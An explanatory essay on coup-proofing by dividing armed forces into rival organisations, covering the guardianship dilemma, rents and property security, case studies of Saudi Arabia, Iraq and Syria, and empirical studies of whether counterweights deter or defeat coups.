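# Coup-proofing with rival armed forces and its effect on property security

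## Why rulers divide their armed forces

Coup-proofing is anything a ruler does to make a coup less likely to happen or succeed. One of the most common forms is counterbalancing, in which a ruler splits armed power among several forces with separate chains of command. The regular army may exist alongside a presidential guard, a militarised police force, a party militia, or an armed intelligence service, and each force watches the others. Saudi Arabia, Syria under the Asad family and Iraq under Saddam Hussein are the standard examples.

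Most writing on divided armed forces is about whether they keep rulers in office and how they affect armies in war. They also affect property owners. Every additional force costs money, and rulers often pay in monopolies, licences and land as well as salaries. A factory owner in such a country also lives among several armed organisations instead of one.

### What counts as a coup

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other elites inside the state to unseat the chief executive. This excludes a revolt by Nepalese policemen against their officers over bad food, because nobody challenged the prime minister. It also excludes Thailand's General Anupong bluntly advising the prime minister to step down in 2008, which was legal, and the Tanzanian army driving Idi Amin out of Uganda in 1979, which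 was an invasion. The overthrow of Mohammad Mosaddeq in Iran in 1953 counts because Iranians carried it out, even if they probably would not have done so without the CIA. Powell and Thyne also leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments invent them as a pretext for repression. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary, so the Soviet coup of 1991, which lasted three days, counts as a failure.

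Coups are distinguished from revolutions and civil wars by the requirement that the plotters come from inside the state, but whether insiders are a ruler's main threat is an empirical question. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik could establish how 303 authoritarian leaders lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Regime insiders removed 205, popular uprisings removed 32, public pressure to democratise led 30 to step down, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. His insiders include civilians, such as those who replaced Khrushchev with Brezhnev in 1964, so not all 205 removals were military coups. But Eschenauer-Engler and Herre found in *Coup leaders* (2026) that soldiers lead most coups and that high-ranking officers are the largest group among coup leaders.

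Officers are better placed than a crowd to overthrow a ruler because they can take over a small but critical part of the state and use it against the rest, while a crowd has to beat the whole state. The strategist Edward Luttwak defined a coup in these terms in the 1960s, and *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) starts from his definition.

### The guardianship dilemma

Any ruler with enemies needs an armed force, and a force strong enough to protect him is also strong enough to remove him. Political scientists call this very old problem the guardianship dilemma. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) opens with Machiavelli's complaint that able mercenary captains pursue their own greatness and the others ruin their employer by losing. Costa Rica and a few island states escaped the dilemma by having no army, but a ruler with a hostile neighbour or an insurgency cannot do the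 same. If he keeps the army small and badly equipped, it may lose to the enemies it exists to fight.

An army can also fail a ruler by letting someone else remove him, as Paine (2022) points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*. Romania's army did this in December 1989. Once protests had spread across the country, it refused to keep using force against the population, and within three days Nicolae Ceaușescu was under arrest. Paine argues that competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so their officers have little motive to save the old regime.

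Scholars disagree about how severe the dilemma is. McMahon and Slantchev use a formal model to argue that a serious outside enemy can make officers more loyal, because a general who seizes power must then face that enemy.

### The tools of coup-proofing

Some of a ruler's tools reduce officers' willingness to rebel, and others reduce their ability to do it. Money is the simplest of these tools. In *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, Powell (2014) describes two broad approaches open to a leader, manipulating military finances and creating armed counterweights. Good pay and a generous budget give officers something to lose, but some of what the budget buys would also be useful in a coup.

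Purging removes suspect officers and politicians before they act. Saddam Hussein became president of Iraq in June 1979 (by Quinlivan's dating) and began a massive purge of the ruling party the following month. *6+1 Questions* (De Bruin 2021) mentions a later case, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's purge of Turkey's armed forces and public service after the failed coup of 2016. Purging is risky because an officer who expects to be removed has a reason to stage a coup first. President Milton Obote of Uganda grew afraid of General Idi Amin and demoted him, and Amin overthrew Obote in 1971.

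Promoting relatives, or members of the ruler's own tribe, sect or party, gives command to people who would probably fall with him. Quinlivan calls the group from which a ruler can recruit in this way a "community of trust". Saddam drew heavily on Iraq's Sunni Arab minority. But a ruler has a limited number of relatives, and some of them cannot command a brigade. Rotating officers from post to post does not depend on having relatives to appoint. It stops commanders from building a personal following, but it also means they barely know their units.

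Counterbalancing mainly limits plotters' ability to stage a coup. In *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, a 2020 Hamilton College interview, the political scientist Erica De Bruin explained that it is crucial for the extra forces to report to the regime independently of the military chain of command. These forces also have access to the centres of power that plotters need to seize.

Luttwak argues that a successful coup depends on speed, with a small group seizing power quickly and the rest of the government and the population quickly accepting it. A second armed force can slow this down even if it is much smaller than the army. Suppose a country has an army of 40,000 and a presidential guard of 3,000 that takes no orders from the army's chief of staff. The guard would lose a war against the army, but it may never have to fight one. If it can hold out for a day, undecided colonels have that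 day to consider whether they would be joining the losing side.

The same dilemma applies to the guard, however, because it can also turn on the ruler. General Abdourahamane Tchiani commanded the Presidential Guard of Niger's elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, and took Bazoum's place in 2023, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026). To reduce this risk, a ruler can set up a second counterweight to watch the first.

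### How often coups happen

Quinlivan counts fifty-five coup attempts in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, half of them successful. By 1980 the wave of coups had ended in the leading Arab countries. Quinlivan partly credits rulers who had themselves come to power by coup and had learned how to prevent the next one. But he also lists causes unrelated to coup-proofing: military governments had failed to solve their countries' problems, the officer corps had lost its prestige through defeat in war, and civilian technocrats had grown more important.

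Powell and Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide from 1950 through 2010, of which 227 succeeded. Ninety-four states had at least one attempt. Africa had 169, the Americas 145 and Europe 12. Attempts peaked in the mid-1960s, with smaller peaks in the mid-1970s and early 1990s. By October 2024 the updated list had 491 attempts and 245 successes, according to *Coups and Regimes*, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) still puts the total at more than 490. The average fell from about seven and a half attempts a year through 2010 to about two and a half a year from then to late 2024, though this comparison is rough because the compilers also revise old entries.

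The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois gives a much larger figure. Its current list has 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 realised coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Powell and Thyne deliberately exclude conspiracies, but without them the Illinois total is still 880, far above their 491. The five extra years at the start (1945 to 1949) are unlikely to explain the gap. Counts depend heavily on definitions and sources. Quinlivan counts fifteen successful coups in Syria between 1949 and 1970, three of them in 1949, while the updated Powell and Thyne list has eight for Syria since 1950.

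About half of overt coup attempts succeed, whichever list one uses. That rate does not apply to every officer with a grievance, because officers who dislike their chances mostly never make an attempt. Coups can also become rarer without rulers becoming safer. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, a study of the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, reports fewer coups over time but a continuing high risk for incumbents, even those who stay in power for long periods. A country with one ruler in thirty years has had few coups, but that ruler may have been in danger the whole time.

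According to allAfrica's *Mali* (2026), Burkina Faso has had two successful coups since 2020, and soldiers have also taken over in Gabon, Guinea, Mali, Niger and Sudan. On 29 August 2026 soldiers tried to overthrow Tchiani, Niger's junta leader, and fought forces loyal to him across the capital for several hours before the defence ministry said it was back in control. Powell provisionally added the attempt to the dataset the same day. Salah Ben Hammou, a scholar of coups writing in allAfrica, links it to junior officers and frontline soldiers who bear the burden of an insurgency that the junta had promised to defeat.

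### Rents, property and the ruler's promise

In economics, a rent is income above what a person or a force could earn elsewhere. In politics, it usually comes from a privilege that the ruler grants. Suppose a guard commander could make $20,000 a year in his best civilian job. His salary is $30,000, and the sole right to import cement brings in another $70,000, so his rent is $80,000 a year. He keeps it only while the ruler, or a successor who honours the deal, stays in power, which is why rents are attractive as pay for soldiers. Much of the money comes from the people who buy cement.

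Property security is an owner's justified confidence that nobody will seize her assets and their income or tax them arbitrarily. Property can be secure under high taxes if the owner knows them in advance, but not under even a modest risk of seizure. Suppose a mill costs $1 million to build and earns $150,000 a year indefinitely. An investor who discounts the future at 10 per cent a year would value that income at $1.5 million if it were safe, and would build. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that armed men will seize the mill without compensation, the value drops to roughly $150,000 ÷ (0.10 + 0.05), or $1 million, so the risk alone eliminates the $500,000 gain from building.

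The ruler is the natural person to reassure the investor, but he faces a version of the guardianship dilemma in which he is the guardian. A ruler able to protect her mill is also able to take it. Before she builds, he promises to leave it alone, and he may mean it. Once the mill stands, she cannot move it across the border, and he may need money to pay his guards. Economists call this a credible-commitment problem, because she can rely on the promise only if something would make him keep it. Otherwise, she foresees the seizure and builds nothing, and the ruler loses years of taxes.

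Where courts are independent, a judge can enforce a ruler's promise not to seize property. Svolik argues that dictatorships have no independent authority with the power to enforce agreements among the main political actors, and that violence ultimately settles their disputes. A dictator may still keep his promise out of self-interest. If he expects to be in office in twenty years, he may well prefer taxing a mill every year to seizing it once, but he has less reason to wait if he fears a coup next month. He may also keep his promise if someone can hurt him for breaking it. Svolik argues that the only effective deterrent to a dictator's grabbing power from his allies is their threat to replace him. He cites Machiavelli's contrast between the King of France, who could not take away his barons' privileges without endangering himself, and the Turkish sultan, whose ministers were his slaves.

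Coup-proofing can make property more or less secure. A ruler who no longer fears his officers can be more patient, which gives him less reason to seize property, but he can also ignore their objections if he decides to seize it. We cannot tell from theory alone which effect is larger. Elites who are strong enough to threaten the ruler do not necessarily protect other owners either, since they can defend their own privileges without caring about anyone else's property.

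Soldiers also doubt the ruler's promises. The economists Timothy Besley and James Robinson argued in 2010 that rulers who cannot commit to paying a wage high enough for loyalty will keep the army small instead. Others have argued that new democracies suffer coups because they cannot commit to keep paying an army they no longer need for repression. McMahon and Slantchev doubt this second argument. They reply that no government can disband an army overnight, so the continuing threat of a coup gives it enough reason to keep wages high. The mill owner has no comparable way to make the ruler keep a promise.

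The economist Douglass North and his co-authors used the term "limited access order" for a society whose armed elites keep the peace because each holds privileges that fighting would destroy. These privileges are valuable because most people cannot share them, so the peace depends on keeping outsiders away from the best land, trades and offices.

Counterbalancing, or dividing the armed forces into rivals, changes the odds that officers will attempt a coup and that they will succeed. Forces that exist partly to obstruct one another may fight poorly against other enemies. Each force must also be paid, and a ruler whose treasury cannot cover this hands out rents. Buyers of goods such as cement fund these rents, and eventually so do the owners of businesses such as mills.

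## How rulers build and staff rival forces

Rulers in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria learned largely by trial and error to divide their armed forces, and they arrived at similar arrangements. Quinlivan identifies five elements that the three regimes shared. Each gave the posts that matter most in a coup to relatives or members of a trusted community, while opening the rest of the state to a wider range of people. Each created a parallel army and set up several security agencies that watched the soldiers and one another. Each also trained its regular officers well, which seems odd for a ruler who fears a coup, and each funded all these measures.

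### What each force does on the day of a coup

If a colonel leads a tank battalion towards the presidential palace, the palace guard is in his way. The guard cannot retake a city, but it may keep the ruler alive and free for a few hours while the ruler calls other commanders. If the guard fails, the ruler may be killed or captured before other forces can help.

The parallel army does the heavier fighting. Like the guard, it can be smaller than the regular army, but Quinlivan argues that it must be strong enough and close enough to engage disloyal units near the capital. A lightly armed militia is not enough. If the parallel army has the same kind of equipment as the regular army, its soldiers have some reason to think they could stand and fight, and regular officers have to take it into account when deciding whether to attempt a coup. Much of its value therefore lies in deterring coups before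 they start.

Militarised police can arrest plotters or hold a ministry. Mehrl and Choulis (2021), in *The Colonial Roots of Structural Coup-Proofing*, mention gendarmes who stopped a coup attempt in Gabon in early 2019, and others in Niger who arrested senior officers in 2010 for plotting against the junta's leader. An earlier scholar predicted that paramilitary police would balance armies, but Quinlivan replies that they have not done so where the army has heavy weapons. Both accounts may be right if gendarmes can stop a small group of plotters but not an armoured division.

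Intelligence services are supposed to find a colonel who is plotting a coup weeks before he acts. If they miss him, they can still tell the ruler which other units are moving. Quinlivan argues that an army threatens a ruler by acting against him, whereas a security service can bring him down just by not doing its job. Romania's army in 1989 suggests that his claim about armies is too simple. Several agencies with overlapping duties are less likely than a single agency to neglect their work and are harder to corrupt, because each has a reason to report what the others leave out.

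Iraq's regime multiplied its security agencies after June 1973, when Nazim Kzar, the ruling Baath Party's security chief, almost succeeded in a coup. His attempt was badly organised and had little political support, but he got as far as he did because he was the regime's only security chief. One of the agencies, the Military Security Service, was independent of the others and had 5,000 people, enough to put agents in every army formation and at every level of command. In Syria, by one account that Quinlivan quotes, President Hafez al-Asad mostly telephoned his subordinates himself, and perhaps only three or four security chiefs had the right to call him.

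Good military training adds to the colonel's difficulties. A trained officer plans for having to defeat the parallel army, so he wants several times its strength. He therefore needs more units, and every commander he approaches may inform on him. If each has a 10 per cent chance of informing, a plot that needs two commanders stays secret 81 per cent of the time, but one that needs eight stays secret only 43 per cent of the time. Quinlivan argues the general point but does not test it. Training presumably also makes officers better at carrying out coups.

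### Keeping the forces apart

Separate chains of command prevent one general from ordering every force to stand down. Separate recruitment makes it less likely that a plotter in the army has relatives in the guard. Separate bases let the ruler keep the guard near the capital and the army far away.

Supplies matter for the same reason, since a guard that drew its shells from the army's depots would have only as many as the army's quartermasters chose to release. Rulers can also ration the regular forces' supplies. The Saudi air force commonly restricts fuel on training flights, which limits how far the aircraft can fly.

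Quinlivan lists these ground forces for 1998:

| Country | Regular army | Parallel forces |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 3 armoured, 5 mechanised and 1 airborne brigades | National Guard (3 mechanised and 5 infantry brigades); Royal Guard (1 regiment, formally in the army) |
| Iraq | 3 armoured, 3 mechanised and 12 infantry divisions | Republican Guard (2 armoured, 3 mechanised and 1 infantry divisions); Special Republican Guard (4 brigades); Special Forces (2 brigades) |
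| Syria | 6 armoured and 3 mechanised divisions | Republican Guard (1 division); Special Forces (1 division) |

### Saudi Arabia

The Saudi National Guard is older than the army it counterbalances. It descends from the Bedouin tribes of the Nejd, in central Arabia, that stayed loyal to the kingdom's founder, Ibn Saud, when some of his religious warriors rebelled in 1929. In the 1990s the Guard still recruited from those tribes, while the army recruited heavily from the Hejaz, a western region that Ibn Saud conquered.

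In the 1970s, the Saudi government chose to base the army in new military cities near the borders and along invasion routes. It put the main National Guard garrisons at Riyadh, Jeddah and Ha'il, between the army and the capital, and sent another part of the Guard to Hufuf to protect the oil installations. This put the army in a good position to meet an invader but made it hard for the army to march on Riyadh.

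The interior ministry had its own forces: the police, the secret police, a counterterrorist unit, a coast guard and a Frontier Force of more than 10,000 men. It was also said to control a shadowy group called the *mujahidoun*, descendants of Ibn Saud's original fighters, who watched over banks and offices.

### Iraq

After the Baath Party took power in Iraq in the coup of July 1968, it purged the army and developed two counterweights to it. One was the Popular Army, a party militia that may have reached 650,000 members during the war with Iran in the 1980s. It was lightly armed and would have been little use against tanks.

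The Republican Guard was the more serious rival to the regular army. It had been a small force in the capital. Saddam Hussein, then a party organiser, filled it with Baathists, and increasingly with men from his home town of Tikrit. When Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, the Guard was still only one large brigade, and the regime held it back. It later joined the fight for the city of Khorramshahr, but one unit returned to Baghdad to protect the regime.

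The war with Iran forced Saddam to enlarge the Republican Guard. It had about seven brigades by 1986 and grew to twenty-eight after a meeting in March 1987 about the danger of defeat. Tikrit could not supply that many soldiers, so the regime transferred competent men from the army, recruited from many communities and drafted college students. The Guard became a better fighting force, but Saddam had more reason to fear it. After the Gulf War of 1991, the regime picked reliable men from the Guard's surviving divisions to form the Special Republican Guard, whose job included protecting the regime from the ordinary Republican Guard.

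### Syria

Asad seized power in 1970 in Syria, where the army had overthrown one government after another. He created the Defence Companies to protect airfields and important government buildings, mostly in and around Damascus, and put his brother Rifaat in command. He also relied on the Special Forces, the Republican Guard and the 3rd Armoured Division, a regular army unit near the capital whose commanders had close ties to him.

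These forces confronted one another in 1984. Asad had fallen seriously ill in late 1983 and suspected that Rifaat wanted to succeed him. Rifaat's four brigades were the largest force in Damascus and had first claim on Syria's new T-72 tanks. On the night of 26 February, the Special Forces and the Republican Guard deployed in the city, backed by part of the 3rd Armoured Division. Rifaat sent his own troops in on 30 March. During the stand-off, the sheikhs of one Alawite group reportedly told their followers to leave the Defence Companies. The brothers finally met, and Rifaat backed down.

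In late May Asad sent a planeload of senior officers, including Rifaat, to Moscow to wait until he called them home. Rifaat ended up in exile in Geneva. Asad reduced the core of the Defence Companies to an ordinary army division on ordinary army pay.

This episode bears on a disagreement about whether counterbalancing depends on loyalty. Quinlivan thinks that a parallel army must have special loyalty to the regime. Mehrl and Choulis, following earlier research, argue that the forces need not be loyal to the ruler, because their separation and their difficulty in acting together protect him. In 1984 Asad feared his own brother, Rifaat, so kinship had not been enough. Asad survived because he had other forces that Rifaat did not command. The commanders of those forces had personal ties to Asad, however, so loyalty still mattered.

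### How many trusted people a ruler has

A ruler who recruits for loyalty can run out of loyal people. Quinlivan examines this limit among Syria's Alawites, the Asads' religious minority. France had recruited minorities into the officer corps when it ruled Syria. After independence, factions purged one another until, by 1970, Alawites held nearly all the main positions of power.

Alawites made up 12 per cent of Syrians, or 120 in every 1,000 inhabitants. Men aged 20 to 39 made up 11.4 per cent of the population. If the Alawites had the same age structure as everyone else, enlisting every one of their men in that age group would give

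120 × 0.114 ≈ 13.7 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants.

Adding the men in their forties raises this to 18.4. For comparison, the United States has slightly more than 2 uniformed police officers per 1,000 people. A government that has to impose order by force, as Britain did in Northern Ireland, may need as many as 20.

The Alawites could in principle have policed Syria at a fairly high level of force, but only if every able man gave up farming, teaching and trade to do it. A country of 10 million people with the same proportions would have about 137,000 men of the trusted group aged 20 to 39. If a quarter of them served, the ruler would have 34,000 men, or 3.4 per 1,000 inhabitants. Quinlivan estimates that a division needs roughly 10,000 men in the lower ranks, so this is enough for three divisions if none of the men go into the police or the intelligence services. That would make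 a formidable guard, but not an army the size of Syria's, which had nine divisions.

Smaller communities run out of recruits much sooner. By the same method, a group needs more than 70,000 members to fill the lower ranks of a single division, even if every man in the age group serves. Saddam's tribe, the al-Bu Nasir, was about 0.1 per cent of Iraqis. In a country of 20 million, that is 20,000 people, of whom perhaps 2,800 are men of the right age. They could provide bodyguards and senior commanders. Sunni Arabs were a far larger group, at about 20 per cent of Iraqis, but a big field army still had to include Shiites and Kurds, many of whom had little reason to support the regime. Rulers therefore tend to concentrate trusted people near themselves, and enlarging a guard for war makes it less exclusive.

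### When a ruler can build a counterweight

A new force can't protect a ruler until it has been recruited, armed and trained. The army can see this happening and may strike before the new force is ready. Armies have sometimes done so, according to research that Mehrl and Choulis cite. A ruler therefore has to consider timing as well as the kind of force to build.

Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that a ruler does better to purge his officers when they are temporarily weak. When the danger of a coup is high, the risk that a purge will provoke one is also high. Sudduth's model is about purges, but the same logic applies to creating counterweights.

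Let *p₁* be the officers' chance of success if they stage a coup now, and *p₂* their chance later if the ruler leaves them alone. A purge of size *c* reduces the later chance to *p₂*/(1 + *c*). The officers will put up with the purge if waiting still leaves them at least as strong as they are today:

*p₂*/(1 + *c*) ≥ *p₁*, or equivalently *c* ≤ *p₂*/*p₁* − 1.

Suppose the officers' chance is 20 per cent now and would otherwise recover to 50 per cent. The ruler can set *c* as high as 1.5 without giving them a reason to rebel, and this prevents the recovery by holding their later chance to 0.5/2.5, or 20 per cent. If their chance is already 50 per cent and would stay there, they will not tolerate any purge.

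A purge also reduces what the ruler must pay to keep the officers content. If seizing power would be worth $100 million to them, he must pay $50 million when their chance of success is 50 per cent, but only $20 million when it is 20 per cent. In the model, he carries out the purge only if it costs him no more than the $30 million difference.

Sudduth assumes that a purge takes time to work, so that a dismissed general does not lose his power at once. Pakistan in 1999 supports this assumption. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was out of the country, and within 17 hours Musharraf's supporters in the army had taken over the state. The assumption is much easier to defend for a counterweight, because building one obviously takes time, but the officers must also stay weak for longer while the ruler builds it.

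Officers may be weak just after a successful coup. The new ruler has shown that enough armed men support him to overthrow a government, so anyone thinking of challenging him will expect little help. Gaafar Nimeiry took power in Sudan in 1969 and within months dismissed three of the officers who had put him there. One of them later attempted a coup and failed, because other officers would not join him. Iraq's Baathists also purged the army and built up their counterweights after taking power by coup.

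Sudduth tested the argument on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. Leaders purged military rivals in 320 of 3,200 leader-years, and the results supported the prediction that leaders purge when the risk of a successful coup is low. *Coup risk, coup-proofing strategy and leader survival* (Sudduth 2017) combined several indicators of coup risk and again found that rulers made fewer coup-proofing efforts as the risk rose. Neither result directly shows when rulers create new guards.

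A failed coup can also weaken the officers, according to Sudduth's doctoral dissertation, *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* (Koga 2013), written under an earlier surname. When a coup fails, everyone learns that the ruler had enough support to survive it, and potential plotters become harder to recruit.

*Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (Kyzym, 2025) examines counterbalancing itself with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in countries that had a failed coup with the change over the same period in countries that did not. For example, if the average number of rival forces rose from 2.0 to 2.5 in the first group and from 2.0 to 2.2 in the second, the estimated effect of a failed coup would be 0.3. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

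Kyzym found a statistically significant but moderate increase in counterbalancing after failed coups in autocracies, and used Sierra Leone and Turkey to check whether the proposed explanation was plausible. The increase is consistent with the idea that rulers build rival forces when the army is least able to retaliate. It is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that a ruler who has just survived a coup is frightened and wants more guards. Because a failed coup gives him both the motive and the opportunity, we cannot tell from the average effect how much each contributes.

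### Inheriting and copying

Some rulers inherited a second force and so avoided the dangerous period of building one. France had created paramilitary units throughout its colonies and recruited many local people into them. These units did not serve as counterweights under colonial rule, because France itself protected the colonial governments. After independence, the new rulers kept the units and used them to guard against coups. Mehrl and Choulis find that former French colonies do more counterbalancing than other countries, and they compare Côte d'Ivoire with Ghana, a former British colony, to show how this happened. Where no such force existed at independence, the regular army was stronger and could deter the government from creating one, or stop it by force.

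Rulers may also copy one another. Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster argue in *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer-Group Effects* that rulers study countries in a similar position because it is too dangerous to learn about coup-proofing only from their own mistakes. They measured counterbalancing by the effective number of ground forces, 1/Σ*s*², where *s* is each force's share of total personnel. Two equal forces score 2. An army of 40,000 with a guard of 3,000 scores only about 1.15, even if the guard surrounds the palace and the army is 500 kilometres away. France scored about 1.7 in 1994, so a high score does not prove that a government fears its soldiers.

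In data on 145 states from 1976 to 2005, countries that had experienced coup attempts tended to follow one another's counterbalancing, but the effect was very small. When the average among a country's peers rose by one force, its own figure rose by about 0.01 in the short run and 0.04 in the long run. In alternative models, the short-run rise was no more than about 0.03. Sharing a non-democratic form of government made little or no difference on its own. A country's own figure from the year before was a much better predictor, with about 74 per cent of any difference carrying over from one year to the next.

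## Whether rival forces stop coups

Counterbalancing changes slowly, so a ruler who faces a coup usually has to rely on the forces he had the year before. Rival forces might deter officers from attempting a coup, or they might defeat an attempt once it has begun. The evidence that they defeat coups is much stronger than the evidence that they deter them, and creating a new force may provoke a coup.

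### Joining the side that will win

Few officers take part in a plot. The rest find out that a coup is under way and have a few hours to decide whom to obey. Suppose a colonel in this position puts rough values on what could happen to him. Joining a coup that succeeds is worth 20, because he gets a promotion, and joining one that fails is worth −100, because he goes to prison. If he stays loyal and the coup succeeds, the new rulers dismiss him, which is worth −30. If he stays loyal and it fails, nothing changes. Writing *p* for the coup's chance of success, he does better by joining when

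20*p* − 100(1 − *p*) > −30*p*,

or when *p* is above two-thirds. He may despise the plotters and still join them.

But *p* depends on what the other colonels do, and they are all making the same calculation about him. A coup with the same colonels and the same tanks will succeed if they all expect it to, because they will join, and fail if they all expect it to fail. This coordination problem explains why plotters try to look as if they have already won. In a passage quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, De Bruin points out that plotters who can arrange enough in advance can just announce that they have taken power, without visibly moving any troops.

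*When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026) models coups as a coordination problem among elites. In the model, a person's weight in a coup comes from arms, command and proximity, and sheer numbers add nothing. Undecided officers also have a reason to move early, because the winners purge the losers.

A counterweight could make it harder for plotters to coordinate before a coup. Generals in a unified army meet regularly without arousing suspicion, but an army general has few innocent reasons to meet the commander of the presidential guard. The plotters may have to start the coup without the guard's agreement and hope that it joins them.

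It could also hinder them during the coup, because the guard's own officers have reason to resist. The plotters would like to promise these officers a future, but the ousted ruler might use the guard to stage a rebellion, so a new regime has a strong motive to disband it. A guard captain is therefore in much the same position as the mill owner, with a promise that nobody will enforce. Suppose that joining a successful coup is worth −60 to him, because the new rulers break up his unit anyway, and that resisting one is worth −80. Joining a failed coup still means prison. He joins only if

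−60*p* − 100(1 − *p*) > −80*p*,

or if *p* is above five-sixths. When the coup's chances are 75 per cent, the colonel joins it and the captain fights. And if the colonel expects the captain to fight, he will no longer put the chances at 75 per cent.

### What counterweights do to attempts and outcomes

De Bruin tested both mechanisms in *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018). Her data, described in *Mapping coercive institutions* (2021), cover 375 security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010. She used more than 2,200 sources, including government documents and coup participants' memoirs, to establish who supervised, staffed and equipped each force and where it was deployed.

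She found that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced. But these rulers did not face fewer attempts, and creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year.

De Bruin also examined sixteen coup attempts in detail, twelve that failed and four that succeeded. Resistance, or the threat of it, mattered much more often than plotters' difficulty coordinating across forces. Because about half of all coup attempts succeed, a sample with three failures for every success cannot show how often counterweights stop coups, and is better suited to showing how they do it. She also checked whether military strength might be the real cause, and found that it was only weakly related to either counterbalancing or coup success.

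*If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, a study of 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017, gives an idea of how large the effect of a presidential guard might be. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* estimates that a coup has about an 84 per cent chance of success if the plotters capture the ruler and 25 per cent if they do not. They capture him in about 56 per cent of attempts where there is no presidential guard and 28 per cent where there is one. If capture were the only thing a guard affected, the chance of success would be

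- without a guard: 0.56 × 0.84 + 0.44 × 0.25 ≈ 58 per cent;
- with a guard: 0.28 × 0.84 + 0.72 × 0.25 ≈ 42 per cent.

This rough calculation treats the associations as causal. The estimates also exclude coups that the guard helped to plan, so they apply only to guards that did not join the plot.

The same study compares two rulers who feared their armies. In November 1960 rebel troops attacked the palace of South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem. His guard held them off until two loyal divisions arrived from outside Saigon. Sheikh Mujibur Rahman of Bangladesh had a militia of 30,000 as a counterweight to the army, and paid it better, but he had no presidential guard. In August 1975 soldiers took his house almost unopposed and killed him, while other troops kept the militia confined to its bases, where it could not protect him.

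### When a new force provokes a coup

In *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, De Bruin (2020) gives Ghana in 1966 as the main example of counterbalancing that backfired. President Kwame Nkrumah was enlarging his guard regiment and wanted to create a national militia. According to De Bruin, army officers resented losing money and recruits to these forces and feared that he meant to abolish the army. In February, while he was on his way to Vietnam, army and police officers overthrew him. Police Commissioner John Harlley later complained that Nkrumah's "private army" had cost more than half a million pounds a year and had received modern weapons while the regular army went without. Police officers joined the plot even though the police were organised separately from the army.

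Ghana also suggests how counterweights could make coups fail more often without making attempts rarer. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État*, set out the plotters' decision in a simple form. They act if

*p* × *B* + (1 − *p*) × *C*

is worth more to them than leaving things as they are, where *B* is the value of a successful coup and *C* the value of a failed one. Suppose *B* is 100, *C* is −100 and the status quo is worth 0. The officers then need better than even odds. If they come to believe that the ruler will replace them with a militia, the status quo may be worth −40, and they will act at anything above 30 per cent. A new guard that cuts their chances from 55 to 35 per cent would have deterred them if they had felt secure in their jobs. Since they do not, they attempt the coup anyway and are more likely to fail.

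In Capozza's model, plotters wait until their prospects justify the risk, so the success rate of coups reflects the odds they will accept, not the strength of the regimes they attack. Capozza uses this to explain why the rate stays near one-half even as attempts become much rarer. A stronger guard should then mean fewer coups with the same success rate, but De Bruin finds the same number of coups with a lower success rate. If the model is right, either the guards also made officers desperate enough to accept worse odds, or the plotters misjudged whether the guards would fight.

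The type of force seems to matter. De Bruin found that new militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect, according to The Strategy Bridge. She also compared Ghana with three countries whose rulers were creating counterweights at around the same time. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba created paramilitary police and stayed in power. Modibo Keïta, who built a militia in Mali, was overthrown, as Nkrumah was in Ghana.

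An army may plausibly find a police force less threatening than a militia that could take over its job. But these are only four cases, and Cuba had just had a revolution, which would have changed much besides the police. The lack of a significant effect for guards is also weak evidence that they are safe to create, and a ruler who relied on that result alone might have enlarged his guard as Nkrumah did.

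### Why the studies disagree

Researchers disagree about whether counterbalancing deters coups. In *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, Powell (2012) studied a global sample from 1961 to 2000 and concluded that both counterbalancing and generous military spending deter coups. But Gassebner and his co-authors, in cataloguing earlier research, recorded Powell's coup-proofing variable as having no consistent or significant effect.

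The discrepancy comes from Powell's use of two measures of counterbalancing. Jin (2024) explains in *Coup-proofing: latent concept and measurement* that Powell found no significant relationship between the effective number of ground forces and either coup attempts or their outcomes, but found that attempts were less frequent and less successful where paramilitary forces were present.

The effective number of forces depends only on their size, so a small palace guard barely changes it. De Bruin's data can be used to build a measure closer to the idea of a counterweight. Jin uses a version based on military units that are within 60 miles of the capital and outside the regular chain of command.

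Böhmelt and Pilster (2015) argued in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes* that dividing the armed forces lowers the risk of a coup until there are about two equally strong organisations, after which further division may raise it again. In data from 1975 to 1999, they found strong support for this U-shaped pattern in coup attempts but not in outcomes. De Bruin, by contrast, found an effect on outcomes but no reduction in attempts.

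The evidence that casts the most doubt on whether rival forces stop coups comes from Gassebner and his co-authors. They tested 66 factors that earlier researchers had linked to coups, using monthly data from 164 countries between 1952 and 2011. They used extreme bounds analysis, running more than three million regressions with different combinations of control variables to see whether each result held. The effective number of military organisations was statistically significant in about 1 per cent of the regressions that compared countries within regions and about 26 per cent of those that compared each country with itself over time. Even in the second set, more forces went with more coups in some estimates and fewer in others.

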